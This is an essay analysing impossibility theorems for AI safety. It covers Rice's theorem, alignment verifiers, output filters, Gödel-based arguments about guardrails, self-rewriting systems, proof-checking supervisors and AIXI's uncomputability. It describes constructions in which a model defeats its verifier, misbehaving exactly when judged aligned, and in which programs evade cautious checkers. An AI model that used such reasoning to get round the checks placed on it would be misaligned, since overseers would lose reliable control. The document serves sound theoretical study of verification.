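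The proof needs P to be semantic because S is not the same program as Q. S has extra code and may take far longer to answer. This delay might matter to someone using the program, but the Turing machine model ignores it. A program that answers after a trillion years counts as computing the same function as one that answers immediately.

The proof also shows that if the silent program has a property, detecting that property is at least as hard as detecting that a program runs forever, so the property isn't even semi-decidable. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a version of the theorem in which every non-trivial property is at least as hard to detect as either halting or running forever.

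A program presses a button while it runs, rather than returning the press as an output when it halts, so Pérez-Acle proves a version of the theorem for rules that judge programs by their visible actions. Suppose such a rule permits some programs and forbids others. The program that never visibly acts belongs to one of these two groups, and no program can semi-decide membership of that group, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

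A checker can at least detect violations of a rule such as "never open the safe". For some rules, it can't reliably detect either violations or compliance. Pérez-Acle's example is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. One program runs T and then publishes which memo it received, so it is confidential if and only if T never halts. Another publishes "0" immediately if it receives the first memo, but runs T first if it receives the second, so it is confidential if and only if T halts. If an observer gives each memo to a separate copy of a program and only one copy has published, the observer can't tell whether the other will publish later or never.

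### What a cautious checker misses

A checker that approves only the programs it can show to be safe will never approve an unsafe one, but it will miss infinitely many safe ones. If it missed only finitely many, we could give it a list of them. It would then approve all the safe programs and no others, which is impossible because safety isn't semi-decidable. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan and Ranzato, 2021) proves a related result for a class of simplified descriptions of program behaviour. With these descriptions, any decidable set that includes every program with a non-trivial property also includes infinitely many programs without it.

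The infinite number of omissions is less serious than it sounds, because every program has infinitely many trivial variants. Pérez-Acle also shows how short a missed program can be. For any n-bit checker that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about n bits that the checker never approves. This program searches for evidence that would lead the checker to approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker ever approved the program, the program would open the safe, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. So the checker never approves it, the search never ends, and the safe stays closed. Anyone who has the checker's code can write the missed program, but an engineer doing ordinary work would have no reason to.

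*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of theorems and concludes that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is right for a method that has to give a verdict on every program, but too broad as a claim about individual systems, because a proof that a particular Turing machine never opens the safe is as certain as any other mathematical proof.

### When a judge function defines the goal

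Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, from inner alignment, which means that the system pursues the specified goal. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that outer alignment is solved and ask whether a program could then verify inner alignment.

A judge function J(i, o) represents the goal. It returns 1 to accept output o for input i and 0 to reject it. For every input, the judge accepts at least one output, and for at least one input, it rejects at least one output. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. The theorem is that no verifier can decide, for every model, whether it is aligned.

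Their informal argument constructs a model M′ that defeats any proposed verifier V. M′ contains a copy of V and has access to its own code, which is possible in any general-purpose programming language. It works as follows:

1. Run V on the code of M′.
2. If V returns "aligned", give an unacceptable output for an input where the judge rejects one.
3. If V returns "misaligned", give an acceptable output for every input. M′ can find one by trying outputs in turn until the judge accepts.

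V is wrong about M′ in both cases, so no verifier is always right.

Melo and colleagues also give a more formal proof based on Rice's theorem. They build a model that simulates another program and then, if that program halts, behaves acceptably. They say that if the simulated program never halts, the new model is not aligned. But a run that never ends has no output for the judge to assess, so this step depends on an additional rule for scoring such runs.

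If silence counts as failure, a model that runs T and then gives an acceptable output is aligned if and only if T halts, and the proof works as written. If silence counts as success, which is natural when the goal is to avoid saying something forbidden, the same model is also aligned when T never halts, because it stays silent. It is then aligned whatever T does, and the proof fails. A model that runs T and then gives an *unacceptable* output, for an input where one exists, repairs the proof because it is aligned if and only if T never halts.

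Alignment is undecidable under either rule, but to different degrees. If silence counts as success, alignment is a Pi-1 question, and one can detect any misaligned model by running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer. If silence counts as failure, alignment is a Pi-2 question, because any program can be turned into a model that runs the program on its input, discards the result and gives an acceptable output. This model is aligned if and only if the program halts on every input, so neither alignment nor misalignment is semi-decidable. Pérez-Acle obtains the same result for the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. When silence counts as failure, alignment is undecidable even if the judge accepts every possible output, because it still depends on whether the model always produces one.

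The argument with M′ avoids this complication. A verifier always stops, so M′ always produces an output, and it doesn't matter how a missing output would be scored.

The computable judge is an idealisation that makes the theorem stronger. Real developers struggle to say what they want, but the theorem shows that verification would be impossible even if they could say it perfectly. The assumption of unlimited memory, by contrast, makes the theorem less applicable to real systems, because M′ has to be able to run V. The argument therefore doesn't directly apply when V needs much more memory than the model it checks has.

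### Filtering instead of checking

Melo and colleagues don't conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They suggest building systems so that they are certain to satisfy the judge, instead of testing finished systems of unknown design. If a model M is sure to halt, we can wrap it in a filter:

1. Run M on input i to get an output o.
2. Compute J(i, o).
3. If the judge accepts o, return it. Otherwise, return a substitute that the judge accepts.

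The filtered system is aligned for every input. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the filter doesn't have to determine whether M itself is aligned. It only has to check one output at a time, which is easy if the checking program always stops. One of Melo and colleagues' examples is an image classifier that should output the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network returns 1.3, a function corrects it by limiting the result to between 0 and 1.

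M must be guaranteed to halt because the filter can't check M's output until M finishes. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an agent that runs a model in a loop may not. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), goes further and states that guaranteed halting makes alignment itself decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed size of L bits, because a verifier can run the model on all 2ᴸ possible inputs, though this soon becomes impractical as L grows.

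Even if every model always halts, no program can check them all for alignment when inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any Turing machine T, there is a model that takes an input of length n, simulates T for n steps, and outputs "press" if T has halted by then and "wait" otherwise. If the judge rejects "press" and accepts "wait", this model is aligned if and only if T never halts, and no program can decide that for every T. A filter can still make the model's outputs acceptable by replacing each "press" with "wait".

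Filtering requires someone to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge would be the main difficulty in practice. A judge that rejects too much makes the system useless, yet a system that gives the same bland substitute for every input is perfectly aligned by this definition. Developers can train a classifier to act as the judge, as they do to screen a language model's answers for dangerous content. The filter then guarantees that the classifier accepts every answer, but not that the answers are safe.

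The judge can also face the harming problem. Suppose the model writes programs for other people to run. A judge that accepted exactly the harmless programs would solve the harming problem, which no computable judge can do, so every computable judge must reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. Filtering avoids undecidability when the judge can compute whether an output is acceptable from the output itself, as with a number that should lie between 0 and 1, but not when acceptability depends on everything the output might later cause.

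Melo and colleagues also propose assembling systems from components with proven properties. This works well for halting, because a finite chain of components that always halt will itself always halt. It works less well for acceptable behaviour. If one component translates a question and another answers the translation, each may satisfy its own judge even though the final answer is wrong for the original question.

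### Which traits does Rice's theorem cover?

Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that we may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They omit the theorem's restriction to semantic properties and state that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. That is false, since the number of states a machine has can be found by counting them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the omission matters because many of the traits we want in AI systems aren't semantic.

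Fox calls traits that aren't semantic "syntactic". The name is slightly misleading, because they include running time and memory use, which may not be obvious from the code. Fox proves that any non-trivial trait that requires a machine to stay within a time limit is syntactic, because one can always slow a machine down without changing what it computes.

Fox then considers three desirable traits:

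- **Intelligence.** If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. Fox conjectures that intelligence requires reasonable speed and is therefore syntactic.
- **Morality.** A self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board may have less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A machine that always deliberates for too long isn't moral, however good its eventual decisions would be.
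- **Containment.** A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless output. Anyone who was watching the tape would learn the secret, although another machine could compute the same function without revealing it.

The dispute is partly about what "safe" should mean. Fox accepts that containment would be semantic, and therefore undecidable, if it depended only on outputs, which is how Alfonseca and colleagues understand it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) likewise applies Rice's theorem to a system's safe behaviour over unlimited inputs.

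Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits, but acknowledges that such traits may still be undecidable. For example, "halts on every input and has an even number of states" is syntactic. We can give any machine an even number of states by adding an unused one if necessary, so a program that decided this trait could also tell us whether any given machine halts on every input, which no program can do.

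The harming proof applies to Fox's version of containment even though Rice's theorem doesn't. We can build a machine that simulates T, using a code that keeps the secret off the tape, and writes down the secret if T halts. This machine is contained if and only if T never halts. The same construction works for any forbidden event inside a machine. Melo and colleagues mistakenly list "ever reaches a certain internal state" as a semantic property. Two programs can give the same outputs by way of different states, so the property isn't semantic, but it is still undecidable.

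Time limits need a different construction, because a machine that runs T to the end may break the limit before it does anything else. Suppose a machine must answer every question of length n within n³ + 1,000 steps. It can simulate T for about n² steps and then answer immediately if T hasn't halted. If T has halted, it wastes n³ + 1,000 steps before answering. The machine always meets the limit if and only if T never halts, so no program can decide whether every machine meets its limit. Asperti proved a more general result in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008). If a set of programs contains, for each of its members, every program with the same behaviour and similar complexity, then the set is decidable only if it contains all programs or none.

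A program can check a machine that has a fixed deadline. If the machine must answer within 1,000 steps, it can read at most 1,000 squares of its tape, so the checker needs to try only a finite number of possible beginnings of the tape. Fox's bus has this kind of deadline.

| Requirement | Semantic? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never outputs a given word | Yes | No |
| Gives an acceptable output for every input | Yes | No |
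| Has fewer than 100 states | No | Yes |
| Answers every question within 1,000 steps | No | Yes |
| Answers every question of length n within n³ + 1,000 steps | No | No |
| Never writes a given secret on its tape | No | No |

Fox recommends that our list of desired traits include some that do not concern behaviour. This is good advice even though many syntactic traits are undecidable, because developers can choose one that is easy to check and that guarantees the behaviour they want. For example, a gatekeeper could require that a program contain no instruction for opening the safe. It can check this by reading the code, and no program that passes will open the safe. However, it must also reject a program that would open the safe only on finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, even if no counterexample exists.

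## Do Gödel's theorems make misalignment unavoidable?

A gatekeeper could turn away fewer harmless programs if it also accepted mathematical proofs. Suppose a program opens the safe only if it finds a certain kind of number. The gatekeeper could approve it if the programmer supplied a proof that no such number exists. It would still turn away some harmless programs, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every reasonable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Several recent papers go further and argue that Gödel's theorem makes it impossible to align or secure advanced AI systems.

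### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a program must be able to check whether a proof follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, is that every consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete.

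The theorem requires only a small amount of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication are enough. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is too weak for the theorem to apply, and it is complete. The standard theory of the real numbers is also complete, even though it has both operations.

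The halting problem shows why incompleteness occurs. Suppose a formal system F proves only truths and could prove, for every program T, either "T halts" or "T never halts". We could then decide whether any given program halts by searching through all possible proofs until we found a proof of one of the two statements. No procedure can decide this for every program, so there is some T for which F can't prove either statement. This T never halts, because if it did, a step-by-step record of its run would give a proof in F that it halts. "The button machine for T never presses the button" is therefore true, but F can't prove it.

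Suppose, for example, that T searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the button machine for T never presses the button, but ZFC can't prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns what a particular system can prove, and another system may prove what the first can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the theorem is often misunderstood as showing that some truths can't be proved in any system. Goodstein's theorem, for instance, states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers. We therefore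 know that a program that follows one of these sequences from any starting number, and gives an answer when it reaches 0, will always answer, even though Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

### The argument for unavoidable misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that full alignment is mathematically impossible. Their argument has five steps:

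1. An AI system with general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program.
2. A universal system working within a formal system F will come across statements that are true but that F can't prove.
3. It must then decide by rules of thumb or outside data, which can make its behaviour unpredictable.
4. Any constraints on it form another formal system, which is also incomplete, so no finite number of layers of control can make it fully predictable.
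5. Full alignment with human values is therefore impossible.

The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), describes perfect alignment as "mathematically unattainable". King's College London's press release, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), instead uses the phrase "perfect guaranteed alignment". The word "guaranteed" matters because a guarantee requires proof, and a system could be aligned, in that it behaves perfectly forever, without anyone being able to prove that it will.

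A real computer is universal only if we ignore its memory limit. But the argument has problems even for a machine with unlimited memory.

### From universal to unprovable

Gödel's theorem does imply that any suitable formal system F can't prove some truths about a universal machine. The machine can run any program, including one that never halts, though F can't prove that it never halts.

But the argument needs the AI system to work within F, and a universal machine is not a formal system. It has no axioms and may never search for a proof. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast universal systems with systems limited to Presburger arithmetic, which they describe as predictable but too weak for general intelligence. But completeness is a property of theories, not machines, and it doesn't determine whether a machine is predictable. A universal machine could spend all its time adding numbers,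 and a machine limited to Presburger arithmetic could choose which theorem to print by tossing a coin.

Gödel's theorem also assumes consistency. A language model that makes contradictory claims in different conversations is not a consistent formal system, so the theorem doesn't apply to its claims.

### From unprovable to unpredictable

Suppose a machine receives a mathematical statement, searches for a proof or refutation for a million steps, and outputs "don't know" if it finds neither. Its behaviour is entirely predictable, even though some statements it receives will be unprovable in its system. A machine can also be unpredictable without being able to do arithmetic, as a robot that acts on dice rolls would be.

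Incompleteness isn't an obstacle to layers of control either. A guard needs a proof only of the property it is supposed to enforce, not a proof or refutation of every statement.

A supplement to the journal version, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, gives a separate argument based on the halting problem. The argument concerns whether an agent converges, meaning that its output for each input eventually settles as the agent learns. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues construct an agent that simulates a Turing machine T. The agent's outputs settle on a constant if T halts and keep changing if T doesn't. A method that could decide whether any given agent of this kind converges would therefore solve the halting problem.

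This proof is correct, and convergence is even harder to decide than it shows. Whether the output for a given input eventually stops changing is a Sigma-2 question, because it means there is some time after which the output never changes again. But the supplement extends the result from arbitrary agents to "any LLM AI agent", which doesn't follow. For example, a language model with frozen weights that always selects its most likely next word has already converged.

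The supplement also concludes that steering an AI system is impossible "for exactly the same reason". But steering something doesn't require predicting what it would do if left alone. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. We could make the agent in the proof converge, whether or not T halts, by replacing all its outputs with a constant. The 2025 preprint also concludes that the same proof ensures that humans *can* steer AI systems, alone or with the help of other AI systems, and the proof can't support both conclusions.

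### From unpredictable to misaligned

A universal machine can still have a safety property that we can prove. Suppose the machine's only connection to the world is a printer that can print only the letter "a". The machine can run any program and can report any whole number n by printing n letters. No program can determine, for every input, whether the machine will ever print a third letter. But we can easily prove that it never prints "b", because its only printing instruction prints "a" and nothing the machine does can add another.

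A fair objection to the printer as a safety measure is that this property is too weak to matter, since a long enough row of a's could encode the design of a weapon. A printer that stops after ten letters could send only eleven different messages (ignoring their timing), but it would be much less useful. Developers face a trade-off between usefulness and ease of proof, but universality alone doesn't determine how severe it is.

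If F can't settle whether a machine breaks a rule of the form "never do this", the machine doesn't break it. If a machine ever prints "b", for example, any F strong enough for Gödel's theorem can prove it by writing out the run up to that moment. So if F can prove neither that the machine will print "b" nor that it won't, the machine never prints "b". This isn't a practical test of safety, because no search can establish in general that a proof doesn't exist. With rules such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", a machine may break the rule even though F can't settle whether it does.

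Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think AI is unlikely to develop an intention to harm people and see human misuse as the main risk. They propose a population of AI systems with different goals that keep one another in check. But several programs running together form one larger program, so if universality made a single system uncontrollable, it would make the population uncontrollable too.

They also argue that the probability of *all* the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially with the number of agents. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all of them do is one in ten billion. However, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and one may be enough to cause serious harm. Independence is also doubtful for models trained on similar data.

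The journal version reports experiments in which language models debated ten ethical questions while some participants tried to change the others' opinions. Open models shifted their positions more than commercial ones. No outcome could have confirmed or refuted the theorem, because it concerns arbitrary programs running for unlimited time and the debates ended after at most about 50 comments.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

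Gumbau Mezquita draws a weaker conclusion about fixed systems, namely that some safe systems have no proof of safety in a given F. He accepts that exhaustive search could, in principle, check a particular system on particular finite hardware. But no program can decide whether an arbitrary safety statement holds for *every* finite configuration. This follows from a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, whose proof turns any program T into a logical statement that describes a complete, halting run of T. Some finite structure satisfies the statement if and only if T halts. Particular safety statements can still have proofs, such as the statement that the one-key printer never prints "b", however much memory the machine has.

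Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger claim about systems that rewrite themselves. He represents self-modification by a computable rule Φ that turns a program x into its successor Φ(x). His theorem is that no program can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. It has three main conditions:

- The successor's input-output behaviour depends only on the current program's input-output behaviour.
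- The silent program, which never produces an output, counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, "rewriting leaves the safety status unchanged" is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because the silent program has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

He then infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no program can decide whether the next version will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. There, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor answers only the input 0. The successor is never safe, so a program that always outputs "no" correctly predicts whether it will be. No program can decide whether the current version is safe, but he assumes we already know that it is.

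The conclusion does hold for some other rewriting rules. Suppose a system displays the code of a program T and then replaces itself with the button machine for T, without pressing the button before it does so. The current version is clearly safe, but no program can decide for every T whether the successor will ever press the button.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The one-key printer is a counterexample, because a machine that can rewrite all its software but not its printer can compute new functions forever without ever printing "b". A proof of lasting safety only needs to show that the first version is safe and that every permitted rewrite preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita recognises that restricting the permitted rewrites can avoid his theorem but reduces the system's ability to improve itself,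 and he says that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

He argues that using one advanced AI system to supervise another only moves the problem, because a supervisor able to check a general system must itself be general and will also need supervision. His formal result assumes that supervisors rewrite themselves in ways that could make them unsafe. But a supervisor could instead be a small, fixed program that checks proofs. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes great ingenuity, so a simple checker can approve a much more capable system if that system supplies a proof of its own safety. The checker will, however, reject safe systems that can't supply one.

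Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second theorem, creates a more specific difficulty for self-modification. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in F that an action is safe, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, the agent would need to prove in F that whatever F proves safe really is safe. But F can prove "if F proves A, then A is true" only when F already proves A, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. The agent therefore can't give blanket approval in this way, though it could still check each of the successor's proofs, or use a stronger system to approve a successor that relies on a weaker one.

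### Gödel and guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the filters meant to stop a language model from answering prompts its operator forbids. Vassilev concludes that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them. Suppose a program searches all possible proofs until it finds a valid one for such a statement, then outputs x. If n is a million, writing n down takes 20 bits, and if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020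 bits long. It would then output a prompt proved to require a program longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no reliable checker can verify a statement of this kind for such a large n.

The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy blocks, so the guardrails have already stopped every prompt in the proof. The theorem would still apply to a filter that blocks everything and so lets no harmful prompt through. The conclusion about security depends on treating a limit on what a checker can prove about a prompt as a limit on what a filter can block.

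Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. With that limit, the statement about program length may be false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker can't verify the statement, but a checker should not verify a false statement.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the connection more carefully, presenting Gödel's theorem as a historical analogy for its own impossibility results and stating that they don't follow from it. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails is sensible, but the evidence for it is the many attacks that have already succeeded against real systems.

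## Can the best agent for a measurable objective be a Turing machine?

Arguments about advanced AI often assume both that the system is a Turing machine and that it pursues a measurable objective as well as possible. In general, these assumptions conflict. If an agent must deal with every world that a program could simulate, no Turing machine is the best agent. This holds even when the objective is a discounted sum of rewards, which a program can compute to any precision.

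### AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of perfect intelligence with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a one-line formula for its action at step k, which is easier to read in two parts:

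aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current step, and m is the last step that counts.
- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step.
- U is a universal machine. It runs a program q, which takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, so each q is one possible world.
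- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves a world's weight.
- W is the total weight of the worlds that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions.
- Each Σ(or) adds up the possible observations and rewards at a step, and each max picks the best action for that step. The argmax at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its history. In the 10-bit program, pressing a button earns 1 and waiting earns 0. The 12-bit program swaps these rewards. The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats the shorter program as four times as likely and presses the button.

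Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is an agent's expected reward across all computable worlds, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that neither the score nor AIXI is computable.

### A world that simulates the agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine the formula uses. Suppose, for contradiction, that a program A computes AIXI's actions. We could then write a program for a world that does the following on each turn:

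1. Run A on the history so far to find out what AIXI would do.
2. If the agent has always done what A would do, pay a reward of 0.
3. If the agent has ever done anything else, pay a reward of 1 on this turn and every later one.

AIXI always does what A would do, so it earns nothing in this world. Since the world is computable, AIXI gave it some positive weight w at the start. That weight can't have shrunk relative to the total, because the rewards have all matched what this world predicts. AIXI also learns to predict the rewards that its own behaviour brings, so the reward it expects from continuing to act as A would falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But a single different action would earn full reward forever in this world, so the expected reward from deviating is at least w. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would eventually deviate, which contradicts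 the assumption that A computes its actions.

For every deterministic computable agent, there is a computable world of the same kind that never gives it any reward, although the agent would have earned full reward by departing once from its usual behaviour.

### How far AIXI is from computable

A quantity is limit computable if a program can output an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer. The program need not indicate when a guess is close. For example, a program can output "no" to a halting question until the inspected program halts, and "yes" from then on. In the arithmetical hierarchy, the level Delta-n contains the questions that are both Sigma-n and Pi-n. Delta-1 contains the decidable questions, and Delta-2 contains the limit-computable ones.

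Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because ordinary programs can't approximate anything above that level. They derived upper bounds on the level of computability of several agents. An agent is near-optimal if its expected reward is always within a chosen margin ε of the best possible.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows which computable world it is in | Delta-2 | Delta-1 |
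| AIXI with a fixed last step | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |
| AIXI with an endless future, original definition | Delta-4 | Delta-3 |
| AIXI with an endless future, revised definition | Delta-3 | Delta-2 |

A Turing machine can be a near-optimal agent in a known world, because it only needs to plan far enough ahead that discounting makes all later rewards negligible. Uncertainty over all computable worlds makes near-optimal behaviour uncomputable. For some choices of universal machine, even a near-optimal version of the original AIXI could settle any Pi-2 question, such as whether a program halts on every input.

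Exact optimality is harder than near-optimality because of ties. Suppose waiting is worth 1/2. Pressing a button is worth 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ if a program T halts after n steps with output 1, 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ if it halts after n steps with output 0, and 1/2 if it never halts. A program can compute both values to any precision, but no program always chooses a best action. If one did, we could write a T that runs that program on this decision, outputs 0 if the program chooses to press, and outputs 1 if it chooses to wait. The program's choice would then be wrong either way. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can run T for seven steps and, if T hasn't halted, choose either action, because the two values then differ by less than 0.01.

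The original definition of AIXI has a further problem when the agent's future is endless. It counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever, but some of the programs that serve as worlds eventually stop producing observations. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues forever with no more rewards. The original AIXI chooses the tiny reward. Computing such choices requires determining which programs will keep producing output, which raises AIXI's level in the hierarchy. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, and under it near-optimal AIXI is limit computable.

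In later work on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability in a world that stops as ignorance about what happens next, instead of the usual reading, that the agent dies. Their reading also lowers the level of the value function and includes the revised definition as a special case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the computability results to agents that seek information instead of reward. These agents have limit-computable near-optimal versions if their future is finite.

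Limit computability is a weak guarantee, because a program can take arbitrarily long to converge to AIXI's choice. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations would need very rapid growth in computing power to achieve linear gains in intelligence.

### Two players who predict each other

AIXI considers only computable worlds, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Giving both the agent and its possible worlds a halting oracle doesn't help. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for the enlarged set of worlds is again too hard to compute to belong to that set, and that the same happens with any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

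Matching pennies shows why equally capable agents have trouble predicting each other. Two players each choose heads or tails, and Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, while Player 2 wins a dollar if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are Turing machines with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's code. Could both predict the other's choice correctly and play to win?

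1. Suppose Player 1 plays heads. Player 2 predicts this and plays tails.
2. Player 1 predicts tails and therefore plays tails, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Suppose instead that Player 1 plays tails. Player 2 predicts this and plays heads.
4. Player 1 predicts heads and therefore plays heads, which is again a contradiction.

If both players try to predict each other by simulation, Player 1 runs Player 2's code, which runs Player 1's code, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice. Prediction is easy when only one player attempts it. For example, if Player 2 alternates between heads and tails, Player 1 can run Player 2's code and win every round.

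Game theorists solve matching pennies by letting the players randomise. If each plays heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But game theory starts with a list of players and treats them differently from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to derive the same result for players who are ordinary parts of a world that a program can simulate.

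### Answering at random

Their solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A program M asks it whether some program N outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
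- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle answered "yes" more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer "no" every time. If the oracle answered "yes" less than half the time, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer "yes" with probability 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

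Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for all programs at once, and use it to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if "no". The probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, and the oracle can answer at random only if the actions are equally good, so the agent always takes a best action.

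In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that Player 1 and Player 2 play heads. For Player 1, heads wins with probability s₂ and tails with probability 1 − s₂, so the formula gives s₂. Player 1 therefore asks whether s₂ is greater than 1/2. For Player 2, the formula gives 1 − s₁.

If s₂ were greater than 1/2, Player 1 would always play heads. Then 1 − s₁ would be 0 and Player 2 would always play tails, making s₂ equal to 0. If s₂ were less than 1/2, Player 1 would always play tails and Player 2 would always play heads, making s₂ equal to 1. So s₂ must be 1/2. The same reasoning shows that s₁ is 1/2 too. Each player knows the other's odds but can't predict the other's choice, because every call to the oracle uses independent randomness.

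Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In a game with several equilibria, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach.

### Learning about an equal

A more realistic player doesn't have the opponent's code and has to learn from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player with beliefs about that set.

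In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect in every round. One small set of strategies consists of those that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best strategy against an unknown member of this set is also in the set. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is typical, because an agent that learns about its environment in this way usually has to be more powerful than the environment.

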